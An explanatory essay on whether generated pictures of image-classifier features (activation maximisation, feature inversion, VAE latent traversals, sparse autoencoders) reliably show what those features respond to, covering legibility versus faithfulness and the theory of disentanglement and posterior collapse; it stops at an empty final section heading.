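# Do generated pictures of a neural network's internal features carry meaning?

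## How a generated picture of an internal feature is made

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a label, such as "candle" or "school bus", to a photograph. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every number inside it, but the numbers come without a description of what they stand for. One common way to get a description is to have a computer generate a picture for a chosen part of the network, then describe what the picture shows. Researchers call this feature visualisation.

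The approach follows an earlier one in neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the field, begins with this experiment. An image that strongly excites a cell is called one of its preferred stimuli, and researchers can look for preferred stimuli in an artificial network too.

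### Units, features and activations

The first layer of a classifier receives the pixel values, each later layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output, and the last layer holds one number for each possible label. A unit is one measurable component of a layer, and its activation is its value for a given image. Many image networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filter at every position of the image. In these networks, a unit can be a neuron, which is one filter at one position, or a channel, which is that filter at all positions.

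CaffeNet, a network used in much of the older work, has eight layers and was trained on about 1.3 million labelled photographs from ImageNet. Its sixth layer, fc6, has 4,096 units, and its last layer has 1,000, one for each ImageNet label.

A researcher may also want to explain something spread over many units. A layer's activations define a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A direction in this space is a weighted mix of units, and its activation is the weighted sum of theirs. In an example from *Feature Visualization* (2017), adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron produces a picture of a black and white mosaic. Even random directions often gave interpretable pictures, though less often than single neurons did. Here, "feature" means either a single unit or a direction across many.

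### Activation maximisation

The simplest way to study a feature is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those with the highest activations. The result can be ambiguous. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph alone does not tell a researcher whether the bird or the branch caused the response. The collection may also lack the most informative images. Activation maximisation therefore builds an image from scratch. Write a(x) for the activation of the chosen feature when the network receives image x. The task is to find

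x* = arg maxₓ a(x),

that is, the image x* for which a(x) is as large as possible. No one can try every image, so the computer climbs towards a high value in small steps. It starts from random pixels and works out, for every pixel value, how a slight increase would change the activation. This set of slopes is the gradient. It then moves all pixel values a little in the direction that raises the activation:

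xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ,

where ε is the size of the step. Training a network uses the same kind of calculation, but there the network's own parameters change. Here they stay fixed and only the image changes.

Without added constraints, this search usually ends in noise. An input image for CaffeNet measures 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, so the search can alter 154,587 numbers separately. Nearly all the images it could produce look like nothing recognisable, and many of these activate the feature strongly. In one example from the 2019 survey, the search for CaffeNet's "bell pepper" unit produced a fine-grained pattern that no person would recognise, but the network classified it as a bell pepper. The causes of the noise are only partly clear. *Feature Visualization* attributes an important part of it to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values, because these leave a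 checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

Researchers responded by adding a penalty R(x) for images that look unnatural, so the search maximises a(x) − R(x). The penalty may increase with the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth images. Other methods blur the image at every step, or shift and rotate it slightly so that only patterns that survive the movement can build up. These measures made the pictures much easier to recognise, but they mostly act on small neighbourhoods of pixels. The bell pepper search now produced several pieces of pepper scattered over the image, but no whole pepper.

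### Searching a generator's latent code

A stronger constraint is to search only among images that a trained generator can produce. A generator is a model that turns a list of numbers, called the latent code, into an image. Because it has learned from photographs, most codes in the normal range give an image with plausible colours and shapes. But some of what appears in the picture may come from the generator and not from the feature.

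Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, introduced this version. They connected a generator G to the network under study and searched for the code h that maximises

a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖.

The first term is the feature's activation for the generated image. The second is a small penalty on large codes, with λ set to 0.005. Both networks stay fixed, and the gradient runs from the feature back through the classifier, the image and the generator to the code.

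Their generator came from earlier work by two members of the team, who had trained it to rebuild photographs from the 4,096 activations of CaffeNet's fc6 layer. They trained it to produce images that were close to the original photographs, that gave similar activations to the originals in a comparison network, and that a further network, the discriminator, could not tell from real photographs. Training a generator against a discriminator is the basis of a generative adversarial network, or GAN.

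With generators built on the earlier, convolutional layers, the search typically produced repeated fragments. Codes from fully connected layers such as fc6 gave much more coherent scenes, possibly because each number in them depends on the whole image and can carry information about how many objects there are and where. The fc6 generator also worked for classifiers other than CaffeNet, but the pictures tended to get worse the more the classifier's design differed from CaffeNet's.

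### One unit from start to finish

This example uses an imagined unit, number 40 in the fifth layer of CaffeNet, about which nothing is known yet. The figures below are invented, but the procedure is the one from 2016.

The researcher starts with a code of 4,096 random numbers. The generator turns the code into an image, a brownish blur, which the classifier processes as it would any photograph. Unit 40 has an activation of 0.4. The computer works backwards from this activation to find a slope for each of the 4,096 numbers. The slope for the 17th number is +0.30, so raising that number slightly would raise the activation. The slope for the 903rd is −0.20, so that number needs to be lowered instead. With a step size of 0.5, each number changes by half its slope, ignoring the tiny effect of the penalty. The 17th number goes from 1.20 to 1.35 and the 903rd from 0.05 to −0.05.

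Activations in fc6 are never negative, so Nguyen and his co-authors clipped every number in the code to between zero and three standard deviations, calculated from real photographs. Clipping sets the 903rd number back to 0. This improved the images substantially.

The generator draws a new image from the corrected code, the classifier processes it, and the cycle repeats. After twenty rounds, the activation has reached 6 and the blur has broken up into curved edges. After two hundred, the activation has levelled off at about 38, and the finished picture shows rows of overlapping rounded plates, evenly lit, on what looks like a sloping surface. A person looking at it might label unit 40 "roof tiles".

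The formula does not fix some of the search's settings, such as the number of rounds, the step size and the weight of the penalty. Nguyen and colleagues tried random combinations and kept those that gave the best-looking images, because they wanted pictures that people could interpret. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognisable the image was.

Current versions replace the GAN-style generator with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages until an image remains. *DEXTER* (2025) describes a system that searches for a text prompt. Stable Diffusion, which is kept fixed, generates an image from the prompt, the classifier processes the image, and the system propagates the gradient back to the prompt. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects that using a prompt loses information,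 and proposes EnergyDPS, a diffusion-based method intended to avoid that loss.

### Turning a layer's activations back into an image

Feature inversion, unlike activation maximisation, starts from a photograph. The researcher passes the photograph through the network, keeps only the activations of one layer, and uses a generator to produce an image from them. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) argues that the closer this image is to the original, the more information about the photograph the activations must have kept.

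A layer can keep a lot of information about its input. The same paper uses a version of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, as an example. The model turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours into a grid of 14 by 14 positions with 768 numbers each. Both the image and the grid contain 150,528 numbers, so the layer doesn't have to discard any information for lack of room.

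Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, built an inverter on a ready-made diffusion model. They applied it to three classifiers, including ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, and the more recent ConvNeXt. For ResNet50, the inverter's input is the output of the last layer with a spatial layout, a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 numbers each. The original diffusion model stays frozen, while a trainable copy of some of its parts receives the grid and adds corrections at several points in the process. The text prompt is always the same generic request for a detailed, professional image. Training took about two days per classifier, and every new classifier or layer needs its own inverter.

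The team wanted a natural-looking image that produces the same activations as the photograph when it goes through the classifier. The image did not have to copy the photograph exactly. Many images may produce those activations, and the diffusion model generates a different one for each random starting point, or seed. The team measured how well the activations matched with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

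| Classifier | Input to the inverter | Cosine similarity | Original top label among the top five for the new image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | full grid | 0.40 | 87% |
| ConvNeXt | full grid | 0.61 | 94% |
| ResNet50 | grid averaged over positions | 0.09 | 47% |
| ConvNeXt | grid averaged over positions | 0.18 | 42% |

An inverted image reflects a whole layer. To picture a single feature, Neukirch and colleagues weakened one component of the activations to a quarter of its strength. For each of five seeds, they generated one image from the original activations and one from the altered activations, then subtracted one from the other. They took the median difference at each pixel to make a difference map. For photographs of the indigo bunting, a small blue bird, three components of ConvNeXt's activations gave maps that the team associated with the sky and background, the bird's head and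 breast, and the branches and leaves.

Inversion has improved since. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) reports a method that first estimates a rough distribution from the activations, then transforms a sample from it into an image. Other vision models, which had never received data from the inverted network, largely gave the same outputs for the recovered images as for the originals.

### Autoencoders and latent traversal

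The third technique starts with an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The encoder E turns an input x into a code z, and the decoder D turns z into a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts both networks together to reduce the reconstruction error, often the sum of the squared differences between the input and its reconstruction, ‖x − D(z)‖². If the code is much shorter than the input, the encoder has to leave something out, and the error depends on what it keeps. When the input is an image, the decoder is a generator.

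In an ordinary autoencoder the codes of real images may leave large gaps between them, and a code from a gap decodes to something meaningless. A variational autoencoder, or VAE, reduces the problem. Its encoder gives a small cloud of possible codes for each image, described by an average and a spread for every number in the code, and the decoder has to work from a random draw out of that cloud. Training minimises

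reconstruction error + β · KL(cloud ‖ standard cloud).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the image's cloud departs from a fixed standard cloud, centred on zero with a spread of one in every direction. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that this term stops the encoder from shrinking each cloud to a single point and keeps the space of codes well covered. β sets the weight of this term, and when β is 1 the formula is that of the original VAE. Higher values can make the numbers in a code vary more independently of each other, but *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) notes that reconstructions are often worse.

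A latent traversal uses the trained decoder to show what one number in the code does. *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020) describes a typical procedure. The encoder computes the code of a starting image. The researcher then varies one number from −2.5 to 2.5 in equal steps, holds the others fixed, and decodes each version to produce a row of images. If a face turns from left to right along the row and nothing else changes, the researcher labels that number "direction of the face".

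With a small change, the technique also works on the autoencoders inside current image generators. Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, studied those of Stable Diffusion and FLUX, whose code is a small grid with 4 to 32 channels. They added the same amount to one channel at every position and decoded the result. Small amounts changed only the image's colours, while larger ones also began to alter edges and textures. These autoencoders are trained with β around one millionth, so training prioritises accurate reconstruction far more than a tidy code.

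### Codes learned from a network's activations

Writers use "learned representation" for three different lists of numbers: the network's own activations, a code that a researcher derives by training an autoencoder on those activations, and the latent code from which the generator produces a picture. These can overlap. For example, the 2016 generator takes a latent code in the format of CaffeNet's fc6 activations, even when the feature being studied belongs to another network.

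In *TraNCE*, Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2025) train VAEs on activations from a late layer of a classifier, treating each position in the layer's grid as a separate input. For ResNet50, the encoder reduces the 2,048 numbers at a position to 1,024, then 512, and finally 32. They treat each of these 32 numbers as a concept. The decoder reverses these steps to rebuild the 2,048 activations, so it doesn't produce an image. To show a concept, they overlay its values on a real photograph as a coloured heatmap and add further examples from the training photographs. They check the reconstruction by passing the rebuilt activations through the rest of the classifier and comparing its predictions with the original ones.

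A sparse autoencoder goes the other way and makes the list longer. It keeps a dictionary of directions in activation space and describes each set of activations f as a sum of a few of them:

f ≈ W s + b.

The columns of W are the dictionary entries, b is a constant offset, and s holds the amount of each entry to use. Training commonly minimises ‖f − (W s + b)‖² + λ Σ|sⱼ|. The first term is again the reconstruction error, which keeps W s + b close to the actual activations. The second penalises every nonzero value in s, so most of them are zero. Some versions drop this penalty and allow a fixed number of active entries.

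Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, ran tests on artificial data with 768 activations and between 3,072 and 12,288 dictionary entries. In their basic setting, with 3,072 entries, about 60 were active at a time. This code is sparse, but it is four times as long as the list of activations it describes, so it is not compressed in the ordinary sense. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the extra length. A layer may hold many more features than it has dimensions, and a longer list can give each feature its own entry as long as few occur together. The researcher chooses how many entries to provide. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that this number is distinct from the number of features in the network, which nobody knows.

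A sparse autoencoder with 8,192 entries in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reconstructed a vision model's activations on new images very closely, accounting for 99.78% of their variance. Its decoder, like TraNCE's, outputs activations, so it doesn't produce a picture of a dictionary entry. To get one, researchers can collect photographs in which the entry is active, or treat the entry as the feature and generate an image that maximises its activation. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) uses the second method for entries learned from a diffusion model. The search starts from an image that the model generated with the entry turned up, adjusts that image's latent code until the entry is strongly active, and decodes the result into the final picture.

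## What it means for a picture to carry meaning about a feature

The picture of overlapping plates for the imagined unit 40 raises the unit's activation to about 38. It may also look like a photograph, and viewers may agree that it shows roof tiles. But the unit may respond to overlapping curves of any kind, including fish scales and pine cones. The search may have ended at roof tiles only because the generator draws them well.

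### Four claims about one picture

A researcher who labels a unit from such a picture relies on four claims:

- The picture looks realistic.
- Viewers recognise something in it.
- It activates the feature strongly.
- What viewers recognise is what the feature responds to.

The label depends on the last claim, and each of the others can be true when that one is false.

Realism comes largely from the generator or the constraints on the search, so a generator given a random code can produce a realistic picture unrelated to any feature. More realistic pictures can also activate a feature less. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) generated pictures for an image classifier's labels while removing parts of their method, MACO, one after another. Removing random cropping and added noise made the pictures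 less like natural images but raised the target label's average activation from 5.05 to 11.7.

Strong activation doesn't guarantee recognisable content either, as the noisy "bell pepper" image showed. Even when the content is fairly clear, the image with the highest activation may not be the most recognisable. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, studied a model that predicts brain-scan responses to video. They searched, without a trained generator, for images that maximise the predicted response of a brain region known to prefer faces. Facial parts appeared in all five runs, but the run with the highest activation did not clearly give the most face-like picture. One optimised image reached a predicted activation of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face.

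A picture can also be recognisable and strongly activate a feature while much of its content comes from something other than that feature. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* reports an experiment that steered a diffusion model to activate a sparse autoencoder entry and match a text prompt at the same time. Across four pictures, the entry's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, while the score for matching the prompt rose from 4 to 41 and the content changed substantially. A viewer who saw only the last picture could easily have attributed the prompt's content to the feature.

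### Legible, faithful and semantically grounded

A picture is legible if independent viewers recognise the same content in it. It is faithful if its content is what drives the feature. It is semantically grounded if it is both, so that the content viewers recognise predicts how the feature responds to new images.

Let c be the content that viewers recognise. Grounding requires at least that, averaged over new images,

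a(image with c) − a(same image without c) > 0,

where a is again the feature's activation. A small positive difference is not enough for a useful label. If a feature responds to ten unrelated things, each of them passes this test but explains only a fraction of the feature's behaviour. Grounding is therefore a matter of degree.

The choice of new images also matters. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes a unit that correlates most strongly with cats but appears to detect whiskers pointing left. Cats and whiskers usually appear together in ordinary photographs, so the label "cat" would predict fairly well when this unit activates. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher needs images such as a cat seen from behind or whiskers pointing right.

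The distinction between legible and faithful follows an older one from natural language processing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning). Its example is a system trained to imitate human explanations. The explanations it writes may convince readers, but nothing in the training ties them to how the model reached its decision. Legibility is narrower than plausibility because viewers must agree on what they see as well as find the picture convincing.

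The word "faithful" can refer to different measurements. In *A Distributional View*, a set of pictures is "faithful" if it activates the feature strongly, which is only the third of the four claims above. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on substitute measures of faithfulness, which can lead to different conclusions.

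### Hard cases

*Feature Visualization* includes a picture of one unit that shows two eyes and downward-curving edges, which a viewer might take for the top of a dog's head. The researchers then generated a set of pictures of the same unit, with an added reward for differing from one another. Some had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards. The researchers concluded that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. Photographs broadly supported this, and one that activated the unit showed a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

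Suppose a better generator turned the first picture into a sharp, lifelike dog. The picture would be highly legible, since every viewer would say "dog", and it would also contain the fur that drives the unit. But viewers who relied on the label "dog" would wrongly expect no response to the spoon, and probably a strong response to a hairless dog. The picture is faithful only if "content" means the fur rather than the dog. It is not semantically grounded, because viewers recognise the dog. Making it sharper may do harm, because clear eyes and a clear nose draw attention away from the texture.

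Suppose a unit responds when the main shapes in an image lie along a diagonal. The generator has to draw some objects to show that layout, so it might draw a mountain road at dusk. Viewers would agree that they see a road, but from one picture they would have no reason to pick out the layout as what the unit responds to. The diagonal would be much easier to notice if they also saw pictures of a staircase, a fallen tree and a coastline, all running the same way.

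Real networks have features like this. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 entries on DINOv2, a widely used vision model. Some entries respond to converging perspective lines, and others to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur or artistic style. A picture can show any of these only through a particular scene.

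The same study found an even more awkward kind of feature. For labels such as "rabbit" and "fox", one of the most important entries is active almost everywhere except on the animal, yet it stops being active when the researchers mask the animal out. It seems to represent the relation "there is a rabbit in the image, but not here". Someone shown a picture made for this entry might say it means "rabbit" or "grass", but neither describes that relation.

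*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports fifteen units that nobody had expected to find in an early layer of the classifier InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Their pictures share a pattern that had no name, with fine detail on one side and little on the other. The photographs that activate one of these units often show a textured object against a blurred background, such as the small feathers on a hummingbird's head. But the unit also responds to the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen, so it doesn't only detect the outlines of objects.

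The team then made artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. They rotated the pattern and varied the frequency ratio between the two sides. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations. The name "high-low frequency detector" labels something the team could already see in the pictures and test on new images, so the pictures were grounded before anyone named the units.

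A picture can be faithful to a feature without being legible. Suppose no viewer can describe a tangled pattern, but a computer can accurately predict the unit's activation on new photographs by comparing their texture with the pattern's. The picture then carries information about the feature that people cannot use by looking. If viewers could also sort the photographs correctly by their resemblance to the pattern, they would be recognising something in it, and it would count as legible.

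The closest real example comes from Bladon and Bent's work on a brain region that responds to places. All five runs produced pictures of parallel straight lines, which were more consistent from run to run than the pictures for any other region. The lines did not look like scenes or buildings, and Bladon and Bent declined to interpret them further. They did not test whether the presence of straight lines predicts the region's modelled response to new images.

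Noisy pictures raise a similar problem. Researchers usually suppress fine-grained noise on the assumption that such patterns don't occur in real images. An essay also titled *Feature Visualization*, on the website of the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems, objects that nobody has conclusively shown this. If photographs contain faint versions of these patterns and the network uses them, suppressing the noise makes the picture less faithful.

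### Whether the meaning has to be expressible in words

People can learn a machine's concept even when they had no word for it beforehand. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) cite research that extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. They reject the view that people cannot understand what they cannot describe, and that a picture without a verbal description therefore has no usable meaning. They start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, and propose inventing new words for machine concepts.

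Hewitt and his co-authors concede that a long description in existing words may be possible for any concept, and they object mainly that it would be cumbersome to use. "Fine detail on one side and little on the other" is such a description, and it was good enough for designing test images. On this point the disagreement is more about convenience than about what people can understand.

An experiment can also test understanding without asking for words. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), participants saw a generated picture for a feature, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps of where it was active in them. In one task, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In another, they described the feature in writing. Across six vision models, a model's average clicking score had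 a correlation of 0.84 with its average score for how well the descriptions fitted the images. Some individual features, however, scored well on one task and badly on the other.

It is therefore more useful to define recognition by what viewers can do. Viewers recognise the same content if they agree on which new images contain it, even if they can't name it. A name is still useful, because someone who has never seen the picture can use it to design a test. But Hewitt and colleagues warn that a familiar word encourages researchers to assume that the machine's concept matches the human one. Calling the whisker unit a "cat detector" would be this kind of mistake.

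### Two forms of the criticism

In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert pointed out that when a trained generator makes the picture, it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator's prior, meaning its tendency to produce some images often, others rarely and others never. They arranged the methods by how strongly each one constrains the picture, from an unconstrained search to the selection of real photographs. Trained generators are close to the photograph end and give the most photorealistic results.

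The MACO paper of 2023 went further and called it "impossible to disentangle" the two contributions. MACO therefore uses no trained generator. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over natural photographs and searches only for the phases, which matter more for recognising objects. This is still a prior, though a much weaker one than a generator's. Fel, Boissin and their co-authors acknowledge that an informative picture may need magnitudes that differ from those of natural images.

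The criticism takes two forms. One is that the picture has no clear content, which the MACO paper reports as a prominent complaint. The paper also cites research in which real photographs helped people more than generated pictures did. The other is that the content is clear but comes from the wrong source. For example, Bladon and Bent write that a face-shaped picture made with a GAN may reflect the faces the GAN has learned rather than the tuning of the brain region.

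A stronger generator makes a picture's content clearer but also adds more content of its own. Bladon and Bent used no generator and could not interpret the pictures for the place region. *A Distributional View* uses a diffusion model to get clearer pictures, but notes that the model's prior may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

Defenders of feature visualisation can answer the charge of wrong source with *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, which argues that when a search starts from random noise, every pixel that changes does so because the change raised the activation, so the picture shows a cause of the response. This is a good argument for searches that adjust pixels directly, though even there the article mentions extra patterns that probably lie outside the area the unit responds to. The argument is much weaker for a generator, because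 changing one number in a latent code can alter thousands of pixels together, and the activation may depend on only a few of them.

### The argument in numbered premises

Put together, the criticism has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Compression does not reward meaning. An autoencoder can reconstruct images well from a short code whose individual numbers match nothing a person would recognise.
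2. The generator supplies content of its own. Its prior fills in whatever the feature leaves undetermined.
3. One strongly activating picture leaves most of the feature's behaviour open. It does not show what else activates the feature, or how the feature responds at ordinary levels.
4. The feature may have no single meaning. *Feature Visualization* shows a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several unrelated kinds of input: cats, foxes and cars.
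5. Viewers' impressions do not detect these failures. A picture can seem clear and convincing when any of the first four problems is present.

Conclusion: a meaningful-looking picture is not by itself evidence of what the feature means.

The essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems adds a reason to accept the fifth premise. Researchers adjust their methods until the pictures look intelligible, which the essay compares to trying several statistical analyses and keeping the one that gives a publishable result. The pictures are then intelligible partly because of this selection, so they can't show that the network itself is intelligible.

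Taken literally, the conclusion is a little too strong. A picture of a dog is evidence for a dog feature if dog features produce such pictures more often than other features do. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of dog features and 30% of all other features yield a picture of a dog, because the generator has a habit of drawing dogs. If one feature in a hundred is a dog feature, the probability that a feature with a dog picture really is one is

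(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) ≈ 0.03.

The picture triples the probability, but only to about 3%. If unrelated features produced dogs 0.1% of the time, the same picture would raise the probability to about 90%. The dog looks equally convincing in both cases. The picture's value as evidence therefore depends on how often unrelated features produce dogs, which a viewer can't tell from the picture itself. Researchers can estimate this rate with a null control, in which they repeat the procedure with an unrelated signal in place of the feature's.

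The premises also apply more to some methods than to others. The point about compression mainly concerns latent traversals and other uses of learned codes, and matters little for a picture made for an ordinary classifier unit. The generator's own content is a serious problem for GANs and diffusion models, but a smaller one for MACO. A sparse autoencoder may reduce the problem of mixed meanings if its entries are more specific than single units. The limits of a single picture affect all these methods, including a search that starts from noise and uses no generator.

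## Why compression alone does not produce meaningful dimensions

The row of images in a latent traversal is only worth labelling if the number that changes along it represents something meaningful. The criticism's first premise is that training an autoencoder to compress images does not guarantee this.

### What the training objective rewards

For an image x, let μⱼ and σⱼ be the average and spread that a variational autoencoder (VAE) gives to number j of the code, and let z be the random draw that the decoder D works from. With a standard normal cloud as the target, training minimises

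average of ‖x − D(z)‖² + β · ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1).

The first term compares pixels, and the second is the KL term written out in full. Neither term measures size, position or any other property a person might recognise. A code in which one number controls size has an advantage only if it lets the model rebuild the pixels with a lower total loss.

### The rotation argument

Suppose every image in a collection shows a white disc on a black background, and the discs differ only in size s and horizontal position p. Both are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. An ideal VAE has learned the code (s, p). Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

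u = (s + p)/√2, v = (p − s)/√2.

The old values are easy to recover, since s = (u − v)/√2 and p = (u + v)/√2. A new decoder can do this first and then draw the disc as before:

D′(u, v) = D((u − v)/√2, (u + v)/√2).

A disc with s = 1 and p = 1 now has the code (1.41, 0), and D′ draws the same disc from it. The standard normal distribution is circularly symmetric, so u and v are again independent and standard normal. Both models therefore generate the same images with the same probabilities.

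Raising u makes the disc grow and move right, while raising v makes it shrink and move right. Viewers would easily agree on what happens in each row of images, but neither row isolates size or position. Any other angle would work too, and the images give no reason to prefer one.

*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) proves that rotating the code changes neither the likelihood of the images nor the approximation to it that VAEs maximise. This holds as long as the prior is rotationally symmetric and the encoder can rotate the distributions it produces along with the code.

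Letting the model learn the shape of the prior does not necessarily make the code's dimensions meaningful. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) examines models with binary outputs, such as black-and-white pixels. As the number of outputs grows, the data determine the decoder more precisely, but only up to a rotation of the code.

### The impossibility theorem

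A code is disentangled if each of its numbers follows one underlying property of the images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, showed that the problem goes beyond rotations of a round cloud. Their theorem starts from any code of two or more numbers that vary independently. It states that infinitely many one-to-one transformations f leave the distribution of codes unchanged while making every new number depend on every old one:

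∂fᵢ(z)/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, and almost all z.

For example, if the numbers follow a uniform distribution, one can transform each of them to follow a normal distribution, rotate the resulting vector, and reverse the transformation.

Suppose a training method finds a code that matches the true properties z perfectly. The same images could have come from a process whose true properties are f(z). The method uses only the images, so it returns the same code in both cases, and in the second case that code thoroughly mixes the true properties. More data cannot help, because both processes produce the same data.

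The theorem assumes that the true properties are independent, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also assumes that the method receives no labels or other hints, and that any process could have generated the images. The last assumption is the most open to challenge. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real images may have structure that the theorem ignores, and that some models may naturally learn z rather than f(z). The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but experiments are needed to find out how often models learn z in practice.

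Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models using six variants of the VAE, most of them designed to produce disentangled codes. They trained each variant at six strengths of its extra penalty, from 50 random starting points, on seven data sets of simple shapes, cars and toys. Because the underlying properties of these images were known, the team could score every code on six measures of disentanglement.

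The choice of variant explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Variant and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. A model with a poor setting often outscored one with a good setting because it had a better starting point.

A researcher who has only the images can't compute these scores, because they require the true properties. Reconstruction error and the KL term did not reliably identify the better models. The team also tried choosing settings on one data set and using them on another. The chosen settings did at least as well as a random model in 59.3% of trials when scored with the same measure, and in 54.9% when scored with a different one. Two researchers could therefore run the same program on the same photographs, get codes of very different quality, and have no dependable way to tell which was better.

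### Why the dimensions often look orderly anyway

Published traversals do often isolate a single property, such as the direction a face is turned. Rolínek and colleagues trace this to a restriction in the standard encoder, which gives each number in the code its own spread but cannot represent a link between the errors of two numbers. Engineers probably adopted this restriction to simplify the calculation. Because of it, a rotated code may be worse than the original.

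Their example is a decoder that turns two numbers into three outputs:

(x, y) → (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y).

The random draw adds noise to x and y, which causes an average squared error of 50σₓ² + 3σᵧ² in the outputs. Each coefficient is a sum of squared weights, such as 4² + 3² + 5² = 50 for x. The model can't just remove the noise, because the KL term penalizes precision. Suppose this limit on precision fixes the product σₓ²σᵧ² at 1. The model then reaches the lowest possible error, 2√(50 · 3) ≈ 24.5, by storing x more precisely than y.

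Rotating the code by 45 degrees spreads the influence more evenly. The error becomes 30.5σₓ² + 22.5σᵧ², and its minimum rises to about 52.4. Training therefore favors the original axes. In this respect the VAE behaves much like principal component analysis (PCA), an older technique that finds the directions in which data vary most.

The example uses a linear decoder, but the team's proof also covers nonlinear decoders by treating them as linear near each image. This is a reasonable first approximation for large models too. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) reports that linear approximations explained about 65% of the behaviour of the autoencoders it examines.

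To test the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues removed the restriction so the encoder could describe tilted clouds. On dSprites, a data set of simple white shapes, the average disentanglement score, which ranges from 0 to 1, fell from 0.33 to 0.12. A plain autoencoder, which has no KL term, scored 0.09.

These codes do have an order, but it depends on how strongly each direction changes the pixels. A large but uninteresting change, such as background brightness, is likely to get its own number, while a small detail that matters a great deal to people, such as the expression around the eyes, may not. If two properties change the pixels equally strongly, little in the mechanism favors one pair of axes over a rotated pair.

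### Dimensions that carry nothing

Some numbers in a code carry no information about the image. The KL term for a number is zero when its cloud has an average of 0 and a spread of 1 for every image. The decoder then receives pure noise in that place and learns to ignore it, which researchers call posterior collapse. Storing information in the number raises the term. With an average of 0 and a spread of 0.1, the term is ½(0.01 + 4.61 − 1) ≈ 1.8, so the number stays in use only if it lowers the reconstruction error by more than that.

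*λ-VAE* (2026) argues that collapse reinforces itself, because the KL term pushes weakly informative numbers towards a spread of 1 while strongly informative ones stay active. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) treats the onset of collapse as an abrupt change, like freezing. A powerful decoder makes collapse more likely. Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017) explain in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Variational Autoencoding Models* that a decoder able to model the images by itself gains little from using the code.

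Statisticians knew long before VAEs that, in classical factor analysis, the observed data do not fully determine where an individual lies on a hidden factor. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) argues that posterior collapse reflects this problem and that additional layers make collapse more likely.

In *Neighbor Embedding Variational Autoencoder*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2021) counted how many numbers in the code were active in VAEs with a powerful decoder, trained on images of handwritten characters. A standard VAE with a code of 32 numbers kept only two active, or six if the KL term was introduced gradually during training. With codes of 8, 16 and 64 numbers, the gradual version kept five, seven and four active. The researcher chooses the length of the code, but that length is a poor guide to how many dimensions the model uses.

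The decoder used by Tu and colleagues draws pixels partly at random, so varying a collapsed number still produces a row of changing characters. They describe these as similar to random samples. A viewer who sees only one such row, without a repeat from a different random start, could easily find a trend in it.

Collapse is harmless if the aim is only to generate good images. In the same experiment, lowering β to 0.8 kept all 32 numbers active, but an active number can still mix several properties.

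### What the codes of current image generators contain

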